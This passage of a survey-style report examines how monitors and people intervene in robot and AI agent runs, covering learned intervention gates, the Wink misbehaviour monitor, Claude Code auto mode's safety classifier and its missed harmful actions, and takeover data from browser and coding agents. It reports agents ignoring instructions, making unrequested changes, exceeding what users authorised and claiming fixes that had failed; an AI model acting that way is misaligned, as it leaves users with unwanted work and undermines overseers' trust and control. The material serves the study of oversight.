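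Each method in the comparison could use 2,000 steps of the expert's time. For HG-DAgger, this included the time the expert spent watching, which most robot experiments don't count. AIM's policy succeeded in 82% of drives on new roads, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger, 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert.

However, the experts were neural networks that took over whenever the agent's action differed enough from their own. People are less consistent about when they take over. The participants in *Q-OIL*, for example, often waited until a robot had made little progress for a while. Cai and colleagues did not test whether AIM could learn from such takeovers.

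### Gates that also make the correction

A robot that asks for help still needs someone to answer. In Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, software does most of that work too. While a robot arm learns a task by reinforcement learning, a scheduler repeatedly gives control to one of three controllers:

- The policy that is learning the task.
- A controller that steers the arm back to a nearby point on a successful demonstration.
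- A task-specific program that combines basic movements, such as opening the gripper, with estimates of where the objects are.

The scheduler learns the value of each choice from the task reward, minus penalties for using assistance and for keeping one controller in charge for long stretches. It returns control to the learning policy whenever that becomes the most valuable choice, so handback needs no separate rule. Because a scheduler that always chose assistance would never detect that the policy had improved, the system forces regular stretches without assistance and makes them longer after the policy has passed several in a row.

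Across five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the final policies succeeded in 90% of attempts, while the best earlier methods reached 84%. People controlled the arm for only 0.8% of the training steps, compared with 14% to 54% for the other methods. Software assistance took up another 55%, so the policy worked alone for less than half of the steps. But on a ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

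The quality of the available corrections seems to have mattered more than their timing. When Lin and colleagues replaced the scheduler with fixed odds, success fell from 88% to 75% on the ring task and from 85% to 80% on the towel task. When they removed the task-specific program, success fell to zero on both. A comparable program for the sales office would have to identify the right contract. A person also had to remain available to override the robot for safety, and the 0.8% doesn't include the time that person spent waiting.

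*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a lighter form of automatic correction for coding agents at Meta. At regular intervals, a language model reads the run so far while the agent keeps working. If the model detects a known kind of misbehaviour, it adds guidance that the agent can read but the user can't see. For example, if an agent keeps rereading an unchanged file, the guidance might be to use the copy it already has.

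Nanda and colleagues developed the categories by studying runs that users had marked "Dislike". A classifier found at least one kind of misbehaviour in 29% of about 42,800 runs from five weeks of ordinary use.

| Misbehaviour | Share of runs | Recovery, one nudge | Recovery, several nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departing from the request | 16.0% ignored instructions, 6.6% made unrequested changes | 87.8% | 78.5% |
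| Repeating actions without progress | 5.2% | 94.3% | 73.8% |
| Repeatedly using tools incorrectly | 14.0% | 91.6% | 87.9% |
| All categories | 29.2% | 90.9% | 79.1% |

Another language model classified an agent as recovered if the 15 steps after the nudge showed clear progress and no return of the same misbehaviour. A recovered agent's code could still be wrong. The recovery rates also have no comparison group, and Nanda and colleagues noticed that some agents had already recovered before a delayed nudge arrived.

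A controlled test gives a better idea of the effect. The system found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched the agent, and in 15.1%, about a fifth less, when it also nudged it. In a separate 15-day trial on half of the live traffic, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session, and agents used 5.3% fewer tokens (the units of text that language models process). These savings are useful at a company with thousands of developers, but much smaller than a 91% recovery rate might suggest. In a sample of the runs that did not recover, the most common reason was that the agent ignored the guidance (37%).

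### Checking an action before it runs

Guidance given after an action may come too late. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,184 failed runs by agents working at a command line. Half had made the decisive error by step 7. The typical run became unrecoverable around step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16.

Their gate, HiSentinel, therefore judges each action that a coding agent proposes before the action runs. It can allow the action, redirect the agent with a suggestion, or pause and ask a person for missing information or permission. To train it, Zhao and colleagues use hindsight:

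1. They take a decision point from a recorded run, consisting of the task, the history and the proposed action.
2. A large language model also sees what happened next. It judges whether the problem threatened the task, whether the agent was already recovering, and what an intervention would have prevented.
3. People check the points at which the model recommended an intervention. They rejected 570 of 2,252, often because the agent could recover, or was already recovering, without help.
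4. A large "teacher" model learns to judge actions with the future in view. The small model that will serve as the gate learns from both the labels and the teacher, but sees only what is available before the action.

In the sales example, a labeller who knows that the totals will disagree at step 29 can mark step 12 as a point to redirect the agent. A gate trained on enough cases like this could learn to flag when an agent opens the older of two contracts, before the consequences appear.

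Cases that require a person are rare in ordinary recordings. Zhao and colleagues found more of them in conversations where a coding agent had asked a developer a question. They removed the question and the answer, so the gate had to learn to tell from the earlier steps that help was needed.

These labels are still judgments, because a recording shows only what happened without the intervention. Canale and Soulis instead measured a correction's value by letting the agent continue from it five times. Their method is more direct, but using it to label thousands of decision points would require many more runs.

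With HiSentinel, one coding agent solved 44% of 50 software problems, compared with 30% without it. On 100 tasks with essential details removed, the agent solved 33% instead of 23%. In those tasks, a language model played the user and could supply the missing details. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger agent, improved from 60% to 66% on the first set and from 58% to 61% on the second.

On the 50 problems, the gate intervened 242 times with the first agent. In Zhao and colleagues' assessment, made without looking at the outcomes, 109 interventions were beneficial, 106 were neutral and 27 were harmful. Eight runs that had failed now succeeded, and one that had succeeded now failed. In the earlier formula, *r* is therefore 8/35, or 23%, and *d* is 1/15, or 7%, so the gate helps when the agent's failure rate is above about 23%. This agent failed 70% of the time. If the same rates held for an agent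 that failed in 5% of 1,000 runs, the gate would rescue 11 runs and spoil 63. The estimate of *d* rests on a single spoiled run, but the calculation shows why a gain on hard problems doesn't guarantee one in routine work.

Zhao and colleagues found that missed interventions did more harm than false alarms. With a version trained without the teacher, there were fewer false alarms but more missed problems, and the agent solved only 17 of the 50 problems. They point out that an agent can sometimes recognise a false alarm and carry on, whereas nothing stops a missed error. Their finding differs from that of Vasudev and colleagues, perhaps because HiSentinel explains what to change. The test is also sensitive to small details. When the gate reused stored calculations to save computing time, a few of its decisions changed and the agent solved 18 problems instead of 22.

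Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, also checks actions before they run, but for harm that the user has not authorised. By 12 November, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of checking:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once.
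- Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because developers can review them through version control.
- Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project, go to a classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. It first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, and any action flagged by that check gets a second check with more reasoning. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. However, the second stage also raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified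 the action as one the user had agreed to.

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if it is running without an interface for a person. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 actions on average to accumulate twenty needless blocks, so reaching that limit usually means the task or the agent's approach needs attention.

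Manual approval is a fairly weak fallback. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and most of the 1,053 testers in its trial approved a dangerous command. People may look more closely at a prompt that follows three blocks than at a routine one, but Anthropic gives no figures for this.

### Why the gates would pause at different steps

Auto mode would probably not have stopped the sales agent, because opening the wrong contract only reads a file and the user had asked for the email. Other gates might have triggered, but not all at the same step.

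| What the gate predicts | Examples | Likely response in the sales example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | ThriftyDAgger's novelty test | None at step 12 if the agent opens the contract without hesitation |
| Likely failure | ThriftyDAgger's risk test, Vasudev and colleagues' critic | A warning once the wrong figures make failure look likely |
| Expert behaviour | AIM | A request at step 12 if an expert would have opened the other contract |
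| Users' takeovers | Guo and colleagues' model | A pause around step 29, when a user would notice the totals |
| Eventual benefit | HiSentinel | A redirection at step 12 if the gate can tell which contract is right |
| Unauthorised harm | Auto mode | None |

A monitor that pauses an agent when it is uncertain will miss mistakes the agent makes confidently. AutoIntervene compares the current run with stored successful runs, which can catch some of these mistakes but may also pause an agent that is trying a new approach that would have worked.

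The run most likely to fail may not be the one that would benefit most from help. Suppose one run has a 90% chance of failing, which help would reduce to 85%, and another has a 30% chance, which help would reduce to 5%. A monitor that predicts failure would pause the first, although helping the second would reduce the chance of failure by five times as much. The benefit also depends on who provides the help. A person may easily repair a state in which a written nudge is useless, so labels for one kind of correction may not suit another.

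A monitor trained on users' takeovers can learn their preferences, which no measure of uncertainty captures. It can also learn their bad habits, such as reacting late or consistently missing a certain kind of error.

The best moment to pause also depends on whether the developer wants to save the current run or improve the next policy. If a robot in an unfamiliar position is about to succeed by luck, interrupting it doesn't help that run, but the operator's correction could still be more useful as training data than another correction of a familiar mistake.

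## Recorded takeovers of web and desktop agents

A monitor can learn from users' takeovers only if there are recordings of people working with agents. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* presents CowCorpus, a dataset of 400 runs in which 20 people each did 20 tasks with an agent on live websites. It contains 2,748 agent actions and 1,476 human actions in their original order, with every pause and takeover marked.

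The participants used the CowPilot browser extension. *CowPilot* reports that three of the extension's developers had already tried it on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites.

| Who did the task | Success | Agent steps | Human steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
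| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, about one human step per task nearly doubled the success rate. With the much weaker Llama model, people took almost half of the steps themselves and succeeded less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o took the last step in 52% of the tasks, and the person finished another 43%. People took over only 0.73 times per task, so in more than half of those takeovers they apparently never handed control back to the agent.

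### How much the participants did

The CowCorpus participants were between 20 and 30 years old and worked with GPT-4o. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. Participants also chose ten tasks of their own, and more than half were searches for information. They could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the corpus may contain fewer bad runs than ordinary use would produce.

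The CowCorpus team describes each person's behaviour with four measures, calculated over all of that person's runs. The live version of the sales example, with one takeover from step 30 to step 34 in a run of 65 steps, gives these values:

- *Frequency* is the number of takeovers divided by the number of steps, here 1/65 or 1.5%.
- *Intensity* is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps, here 5/60 or 8.3%.
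- *Position* is how far through the run the human steps come on average, here 32/65 or 0.49.
- *Handback rate* is the share of takeovers after which the agent acts again, here 100%.

| Average per task | Agent steps | Human steps | Agent's time | Person's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set tasks | 7.1 | 1.6 | 93 s | 24 s |
| Participants' own tasks | 6.1 | 0.9 | 72 s | 14 s |

On the set tasks, participants therefore acted for about a fifth of the time and had to watch the agent for the rest. When the researchers asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, their average answer was 4.05 on a seven-point scale, almost exactly neutral.

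Averages of 1.6 and 0.9 human steps per task imply about 500 human steps across the 400 runs, but the total given for the whole corpus is 1,476. The agent's averages fit much better, implying about 2,640 steps against a total of 2,748. Perhaps the human total includes raw clicks and keystrokes that the averages leave out, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. People took about 16% of the steps if the averages are right, or about 35% if the totals are.

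### Why they stepped in

Users sometimes took over to correct clear errors. In one run, the agent chose a location filter from a menu before finishing its search for the product. In others, it repeated an action that had no effect, and the user took a few steps so it could continue. The same thing happened in the WebArena trial, where the agent also made obviously wrong clicks, such as opening "Customers" to look for an order.

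Participants also took over because of their preferences. Sometimes the agent had ignored a preference they stated, such as shoes "under $100". But participants admitted that they had often left a preference out of the instruction and noticed only when they saw what the agent was doing. Someone who asks for toothpaste may not think to name a brand until the agent is about to add the wrong one to the cart. A reviewer who checked the finished run against the instruction alone would find nothing wrong with that purchase.

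People also took over when the agent couldn't handle a page, for example because a component had failed to load. Those who stopped the agent as a precaution often did so on tasks that an earlier mistake had already forced them to repeat. The researchers don't report how common each reason was.

### Four styles of oversight

The CowCorpus team sorted participants into four groups using *k*-means, which puts people with similar scores on the four measures together. The team chose the number of groups, and *k*-means always returns the number requested. With only 20 participants, the groups average five members each, so they are better evidence that people differ than that there are exactly four types.

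| Style | Typical behaviour | What the recording offers a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Few takeovers, usually late, seldom with a handback | Demonstrations of how to finish a task |
| Hands-on | Frequent and extensive takeovers, fairly late, some with a handback | Many human actions, but less evidence of what the agent could do alone |
| Hands-off | Few takeovers or none | Whole agent runs that still need a verdict |
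| Collaborative | Selective, short and earlier takeovers, usually with a handback | Short corrections, followed by the agent's attempt to continue |

In the sales example, an overseer with the "takeover" style would fix the spreadsheet, then write the letter and send the email herself. If she needed as many steps as the agent did, the record would contain 36 human steps, only five of which concern the mistake. Training a policy to copy those steps would mostly train it to write letters, which the agent could already do. The record also wouldn't show whether the agent could have finished correctly once the figures were right.

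A collaborative overseer hands control back after five steps, and the agent takes the next 31 on its own. If it sends the right quote, her correction was enough, but if it types the old price into the letter, a developer learns that the agent also needed to know about the change. RaC, a robot method, ends the run after the operator's correction, so it yields similarly concentrated human data but doesn't test whether the robot could have continued correctly from there.

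Users who rarely take over leave the most agent data, but it is the hardest to judge, because not taking over is only weak evidence that a run went well. CowPilot partly addresses this by having the agent mark the task as a success or a failure at the end of a run and letting the user overrule it. This review matters most for users who never take over.

### Predicting the next takeover

The CowCorpus team trained two open models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, on these recordings to predict takeovers. Before each agent action, the model receives the history, a screenshot, a text description of the page's elements, and the proposed action. It outputs either "ask the user" or "continue". The training set has 1,247 steps and the test set has 251. Both exclude runs by hands-off users because those runs contained no takeovers.

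People took over at 37 of the test steps. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Model | Takeovers predicted, of 37 | Needless requests, of 214 | Accuracy | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0.000 |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 64.1% | 0.243 |
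| Gemma 27B before training | 34 | 188 | 23.9% | 0.187 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.303 |

The paper's headline gain of 61.4–63.4% is in accuracy, measured in percentage points. Gemma's accuracy rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, mostly because it stopped asking for intervention at nearly every step. A program that never asks would also score 85.3%. The trained model still learned something, since it predicted as many takeovers as GPT-4o with 8 needless requests instead of 36, but it missed 29 of the 37 takeovers.

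Accuracy is a poor measure when takeovers are rare, so the researchers also score the timing of the requests:

timing score = σ(*c* − 0.2 × Σ*d*²) / σ(1)

*c* is 1 if the model asks at the step where the user took over, and 0 otherwise. *d* is the distance in steps between that takeover and each earlier needless request, and *σ* is the logistic function. If the user takes over at step 30, a model that asks only at that step scores 1. If it also asks at step 28, the sum is 4 and the score falls to σ(0.2)/σ(1), or 0.75. A model that never asks would score 0.68 by the printed formula, but the published score for "never ask" is 0, so the researchers presumably give no credit for a missed takeover.

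This score rewards a model for predicting when people do intervene, which can differ from when they should. In the sales example, a request at step 12 would have prevented the whole problem. But step 12 is 18 steps before the takeover, so the penalty is 0.2 × 18², or about 65. That makes the score practically zero, even if the model also asks at step 30. A developer who chose models by this score would favour one that waits until the user has noticed the mismatch.

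For preferences, such as the choice of toothpaste, only the user can say what is right, so predicting the user's behaviour is closer to what a developer wants. Models of individual users may be most helpful here. The researchers trained a separate version of LLaVA for each of the three styles that included takeovers. Each version predicted best for its own group, except in the "takeover" group, where the hands-on version did best. The "takeover" group supplied only 11 takeover steps out of 131, compared with 37 out of 296 for the hands-on group.

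The team then built the style-specific models into a new extension, PlowPilot, which prompts the user only when a model predicts a takeover. Sixteen people used it and rated it on six questions about effort, control, fit with their preferences and speed. On average, their ratings were 36.8% higher than those the original participants had given CowPilot. The rating for speed, for example, rose from 4.05 to 5.25.

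Four of the sixteen participants had taken part before and agreed to return, and the other twelve were new. Participants didn't choose between the two extensions or use them in random order, so differences between the people may account for some of the rise. It's also unclear from the ratings whether PlowPilot let more errors through, because people may well prefer an agent that interrupts them less, even when it should interrupt.

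### Taking over compared with waiting for a request

*ProSoftArena* suggests that developers can't yet rely on an agent to ask for help. It tested two agents in the code editor VS Code under three conditions. The agent worked alone, with an expert who watched and could take over, or with an expert who acted only when the agent asked for help. Some tasks needed a single operation, and others needed several.

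| Agent and task | Success alone | With takeovers | With requests | Takeovers / requests per task | Seconds of human operation, takeovers / requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single operation | 55.6% | 100% | 55.6% | 1.0 / 0 | 16.0 / 0 |
| GPT-5, longer task | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% | 2.9 / 0.3 | 47.5 / 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, single operation | 38.9% | 100% | 38.9% | 1.4 / 0 | 20.8 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, longer task | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 3.9 / 0.2 | 62.4 / 2.6 |

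Neither agent asked for help on single-operation tasks, although they failed about half of them. They asked about once in every three to five longer tasks. Those few requests may have been worthwhile, since each agent completed more tasks with less than three seconds of human work per task. But the percentages are consistent with a set of only 15 longer tasks, so the improvement would amount to one extra task for each agent.

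Takeovers were far more effective, but they may not have saved the expert any work. Across the benchmark, people working by hand took an average of 15 seconds for a single-operation task and 83 seconds for a longer task within one program. The expert supervising GPT-5 operated the computer for 16 seconds on the single-operation tasks and 48 seconds on the longer ones, and also had to watch the agent. The averages by hand cover 13 programs, and VS Code, where the expert supervised the agent, may be quicker or slower than most, but the agent seems to have saved the expert no work on simple tasks.

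### When the overseer can't see the screen

An agent's requests for help matter more when the user can't easily watch it work. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues gave eight blind people a desktop agent for three weeks. Its interface worked with screen readers, which speak the contents of the screen or send them to a braille display, so the participants could follow the agent's progress and review its actions. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 applications, mainly office programs.

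The agent, based on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the commands. It failed on another 34% after finishing an average of 68% of the necessary steps. The user then had a partly changed document and had to find out what the agent had done. In one case, the agent added a sheet to an Excel workbook as instructed, but didn't detect that it had finished and kept adding more. In another, it prepared to export a Word document as a PDF but never pressed the final "Save" button.

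Kodandaram and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents that carried on instead of pausing, asking a question or adapting to a correction. For example, when someone wanted custom margins in Word, the agent sometimes applied a standard setting. A sighted overseer might have noticed the wrong menu item. CowPilot's five-second preview relies on highlighting a button and would probably be too short for a screen reader to convey.

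In interviews, participants said they wanted the agent to stop before taking any action that would be hard to undo. "I want it to ask me before clicking something important," one said. Several also wanted to do the task themselves and ask the agent for help when they got stuck, to explain a dialog or find a hidden control. Logs of those sessions would contain requests for help instead of takeovers.

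Some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped giving it a type of task after repeated failures. The success rate therefore covers only tasks they were willing to delegate. A data set built from such logs would have little on sensitive tasks, where a mistake could do the most harm.

### Takeover in commercial browser agents

OpenAI and Google both let users take over from their browser agents. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, the agent asks the user to take control when it gets stuck, and users can also request control themselves, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Google's agent in Chrome has a "Take over task" button that works at any time and a "Give back task" button that returns control to the agent, according to *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Google's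 *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* describes similar controls for a separate agent with a remote browser.

They also require a person at certain points, though not always the same ones.

| Agent | The user has to act | The user only has to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Signing in, unless the session is still active | Bookings, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse |
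| Gemini in Chrome | Completing a financial transaction, accepting terms of service, creating an account | Sending messages, changing data, submitting forms |
| Gemini Agent | Entering passwords or payment details | Purchases, sending messages, changing data, submitting forms |

Google says only that Gemini "may" ask the user to take over. It also lists as a possible mistake that Gemini will ask the user to take over a step it can normally do itself. In the sales example, either Google agent should ask for confirmation before sending the email at step 48. That would be the overseer's last chance to stop the wrong quote, but she would have to check the price against the contract, and a person approving a well-written email may not do that.

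Users have to take over from agents less often than before, at least for signing in. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes how Operator, an early browser agent, handed control to the user for passwords and payment details in 2025. Since August 2026, ChatGPT's cloud browser has shown a separate sign-in form instead, and the user stays signed in for later tasks, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. Gemini in Chrome can sign in with saved passwords if the user permits it. Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords* reported that this lets Gemini Spark, another Google agent, get further through a task without the user taking over at every step.

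Takeover also has to work when the agent asks for it. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer received requests to take over manually but sometimes couldn't because the interface had frozen.

### What the companies record

OpenAI's clearest rule on recording takeovers applied to an agent it has since withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. It kept the agent's own screenshots until the user deleted the conversation, and OpenAI could use them to improve its models if the user's settings allowed it.

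For the current cloud browser, OpenAI promises that the model can't see a username or password entered in the sign-in form and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. It doesn't say whether it records what else users do while in control, such as correcting a date or choosing a different product. When its coding agent, Codex, operates Chrome through an extension, OpenAI keeps no separate complete record of the actions, only what enters the agent's context, such as screenshots and page text.

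Google's rules are broader. Its July privacy notice lists screen captures and other page content from the remote browser among the data Google collects (Google, 2026). For the agent that operates Android apps, Google (2026) says that if the user has left activity storage on, trained reviewers look at screenshots, which Google also uses to improve its services. Users can take control of that agent manually, but Google gives no separate rule for screenshots taken while they are in control.

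### Consequences for training data

A takeover that the product requires isn't evidence of how competent the agent is. If Gemini fills a cart correctly and hands control to the user for payment, it has done what it should. But training it with RLIF, which penalises the agent's last action before a takeover, would teach it to avoid the checkout page. A developer therefore has to separate required takeovers from those the user chose to make, and then separate the chosen ones that correct errors from those that reflect preferences.

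Even when a takeover corrects the agent's work, the record may contain only the result. Suppose the sales overseer had used the withdrawn ChatGPT agent. Its last screenshot before the takeover would show the wrong figures, and its first after the handback would show the right ones. The steps in between, including opening the 2025 contract, would be missing. A developer could use the two screenshots to identify what was wrong with the spreadsheet, but behaviour cloning needs the overseer's actions, and a model's reconstruction of them would be a guess.

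The most relevant runs may be unavailable for training. By default, OpenAI did not train on business customers' data from that agent, so the sales office's takeover would have stayed out of its training sets. This protects customers' contracts and prices, but it means that even an agent with many users may yield few usable corrections.

CowCorpus avoids some of these gaps because its participants agreed to record their own actions. After each task, they saw a summary and could then download the log and decide whether to share it. A company could offer its users the same choice and, ideally, ask them why they took over. The data would probably overrepresent harmless tasks and people who like to help, but would include the human actions that ordinary product logs may lack.

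## How developers interrupt and correct coding assistants

Records of people correcting coding assistants are much larger than those for browser agents. The CowCorpus browser dataset covers 400 runs, while Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. These records divide the work into *turns*. A turn starts when the developer sends a message and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the developer interrupts it. One task can take many turns, so a developer who reviews a finished turn and objects to it may also be correcting the agent mid-task.

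### Four ways to step in

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add discount codes to an online shop's checkout, and the agent starts rewriting the payment system. She has several options:

- Stop the agent and give it new instructions.
- Redirect it with a message while it works.
- Edit the code herself.
- Restore a *checkpoint*, which is a saved earlier state, and let the agent try again.

Redirecting an agent takes effect after a short delay. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, a developer who types a message during a turn can choose between "Steer with Message" and "Stop and Send". According to Microsoft's *Get an agent back on track*, steering lets the agent finish its current action, such as running a command, before it processes the message, while "Stop and Send" cancels the request immediately. GitHub says its toolkit for building on its Copilot assistant also queues the message,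 then adds it to the conversation before the next request to the language model. Steering therefore can't interrupt an action that has already begun, such as deleting old payment records. The developer has to stop the agent to do that.

In Copilot's command-line version, developers can also give feedback when they reject a permission request, according to GitHub. The agent then receives the correction before it acts.

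A redirected agent doesn't always recover. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that an agent given the right context partway through "doesn't get back on track", and preferred to stop it, update the prompt and start again. Anthropic similarly advises experienced users to return to plan mode when something goes wrong, where the agent proposes a plan before it writes code, instead of correcting the agent midway. One reason may be that the agent still has its earlier wrong steps in view, which Bu and colleagues suggested as a cause of failed recoveries in desktop tasks.

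### What a checkpoint restores

Claude Code saves the state of the project's files before each message from the developer. A rewind command lists these messages, and the developer picks the one to return to. She can then restore the files, the conversation or both, according to Anthropic. Her choice affects what the agent has to work with on its next attempt:

- If she restores only the files, the payment system is back to normal, but the conversation still contains the agent's reasons for rewriting it.
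- If she restores only the conversation, the agent no longer sees its first attempt, but the half-rewritten payment system is still in the project.
- If she restores both, the agent starts again from the earlier state. Her original message reappears in the input box, so she can improve it before sending it again.

The last option is the closest to rewind and correct. Anthropic notes that developers who run Claude Code from their own programs can use a function that restores the files but not the conversation.

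These checkpoints are much further apart than those in the replay experiments, where Hu and colleagues could restore the state before a particular action. If the sales agent had carried out all 60 steps in response to one message, the only checkpoint would come before step 1. Restoring it would also discard 11 good steps, and the agent might open the 2024 contract again unless the overseer changed her message. VS Code makes each agent response a checkpoint, according to Microsoft's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, so it has much the same limitation. Developers have more checkpoints to return to if they hand over work in small pieces.

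Rewinding also leaves some changes in place. Claude Code tracks the edits it makes with its file-editing tools, but not file changes made by shell commands, and usually not edits by subagents, the helper agents it delegates work to. If the agent deletes a folder with a shell command, rewinding won't bring it back. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that shell commands make up more than 45% of coding agents' actions, although many of them only list or read files.

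Developers may also have made good changes of their own since the checkpoint. In August, GitHub (2026) announced a rewind command that restores the conversation and the files Copilot changed while keeping later edits. The command works without Git, the version-control system most programmers use, but Git is still necessary for errors that surface late. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and normally deletes them after about 30 days, so a reviewer who finds a bug three months later usually can't rewind to a checkpoint from that session.

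### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that Claude Code users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. If interruptions were independent, a ten-turn session would have a 40% chance of at least one interruption at the 5% rate and a 61% chance at the 9% rate.

More experienced users also let the agent run without any manual approval more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

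Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they oversee the agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. A new user who was asked to approve each step could refuse a bad one before it ran, and so seldom needed to interrupt. An experienced user who had switched off the prompts had to watch and step in. If this is right, a low interruption rate doesn't mean a user is paying less attention.

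But the figures compare different people as well as different amounts of practice. The study included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

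People interrupted for many reasons besides errors, and the agent often stopped on its own. Each percentage below is a share of either all interruptions or all the agent's own stops.

| Why developers interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
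| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

At least 19% of the interruptions did not indicate a mistake, because the developers had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Claude sorted the interruptions by reason, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the sessions.

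On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that these questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. The agents in ProSoftArena, by contrast, hardly ever asked for help.

Among the company's own employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, with Claude judging which tasks succeeded. Over the same period, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The rise in success suggests that interventions fell because the agent or its users had improved, rather than because people had stopped paying attention.

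### Developers reject plans far more often than commands

According to Anthropic, by August 2026 Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the agent's plans, 13 times the rejection rate for individual actions.

A developer can find more to object to in an agent's plan than in a request to run a single command. A request to run a test command is usually harmless, and approving it may be the right decision. If the agent plans to rewrite the payment system, however, the developer can see that it has misunderstood the task, and rejecting the plan wastes little work because no code has changed. Plans are also worth checking for errors because more than half of the failures that Wang and colleagues traced came from the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop.

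Neither rate measures how well people judge the agent's work. A developer may reject a sound plan because she prefers another design, and 97% approval would be fine if 97% of the commands were safe. The trial in which most of the 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command is better evidence that people miss problems.

The 97% figure also excludes actions for which users had switched off the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let at least some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

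Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, is now the default, so new users no longer start by approving each action. They may therefore not show the change in habits that Anthropic described in February.

### Corrections after the turn

The SWE-chat collection lets researchers compare interruptions with objections that come after a turn. By September 2026, it contained almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The repositories' developers had installed a tool that records their work with coding agents. Baumann and colleagues calculated the following rates for Claude Code.

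| What happened | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| The developer interrupted the agent | 4.5% |
| The developer pushed back after the turn | 45.7% |
| The agent stopped to ask for clarification | about 3% |

Developers corrected the agent about ten times as often after a turn as during it. Half of the turns lasted no more than about 20 seconds, which left little time to notice a problem and interrupt, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that developers preferred to wait.

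In one interruption, a user had asked for a change to a README file, the text that introduces a project. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. *Pushback* covers three kinds of message:

- A correction, such as pointing out that the agent overlooked a data field it could have used.
- A rejection, such as telling it to undo a change.
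- A failure report, for example a screenshot of a feature that is still broken after the agent reported fixing it.

The 45.7% counts changes of mind as corrections, such as "actually, let's do X instead", which may follow good work, so it is not an error rate. A small language model labelled the messages, with instructions to lean towards pushback if a doubtful message contained words like "wrong" or "undo". On 100 test messages, its labels matched people's 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback.

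Developers often interrupted Claude Code when it presented a finished plan, before it began carrying the plan out. Presenting a plan made up 0.1% of all actions but was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. This fits the high rejection rate for plans, and some of these interruptions may be rejected plans.

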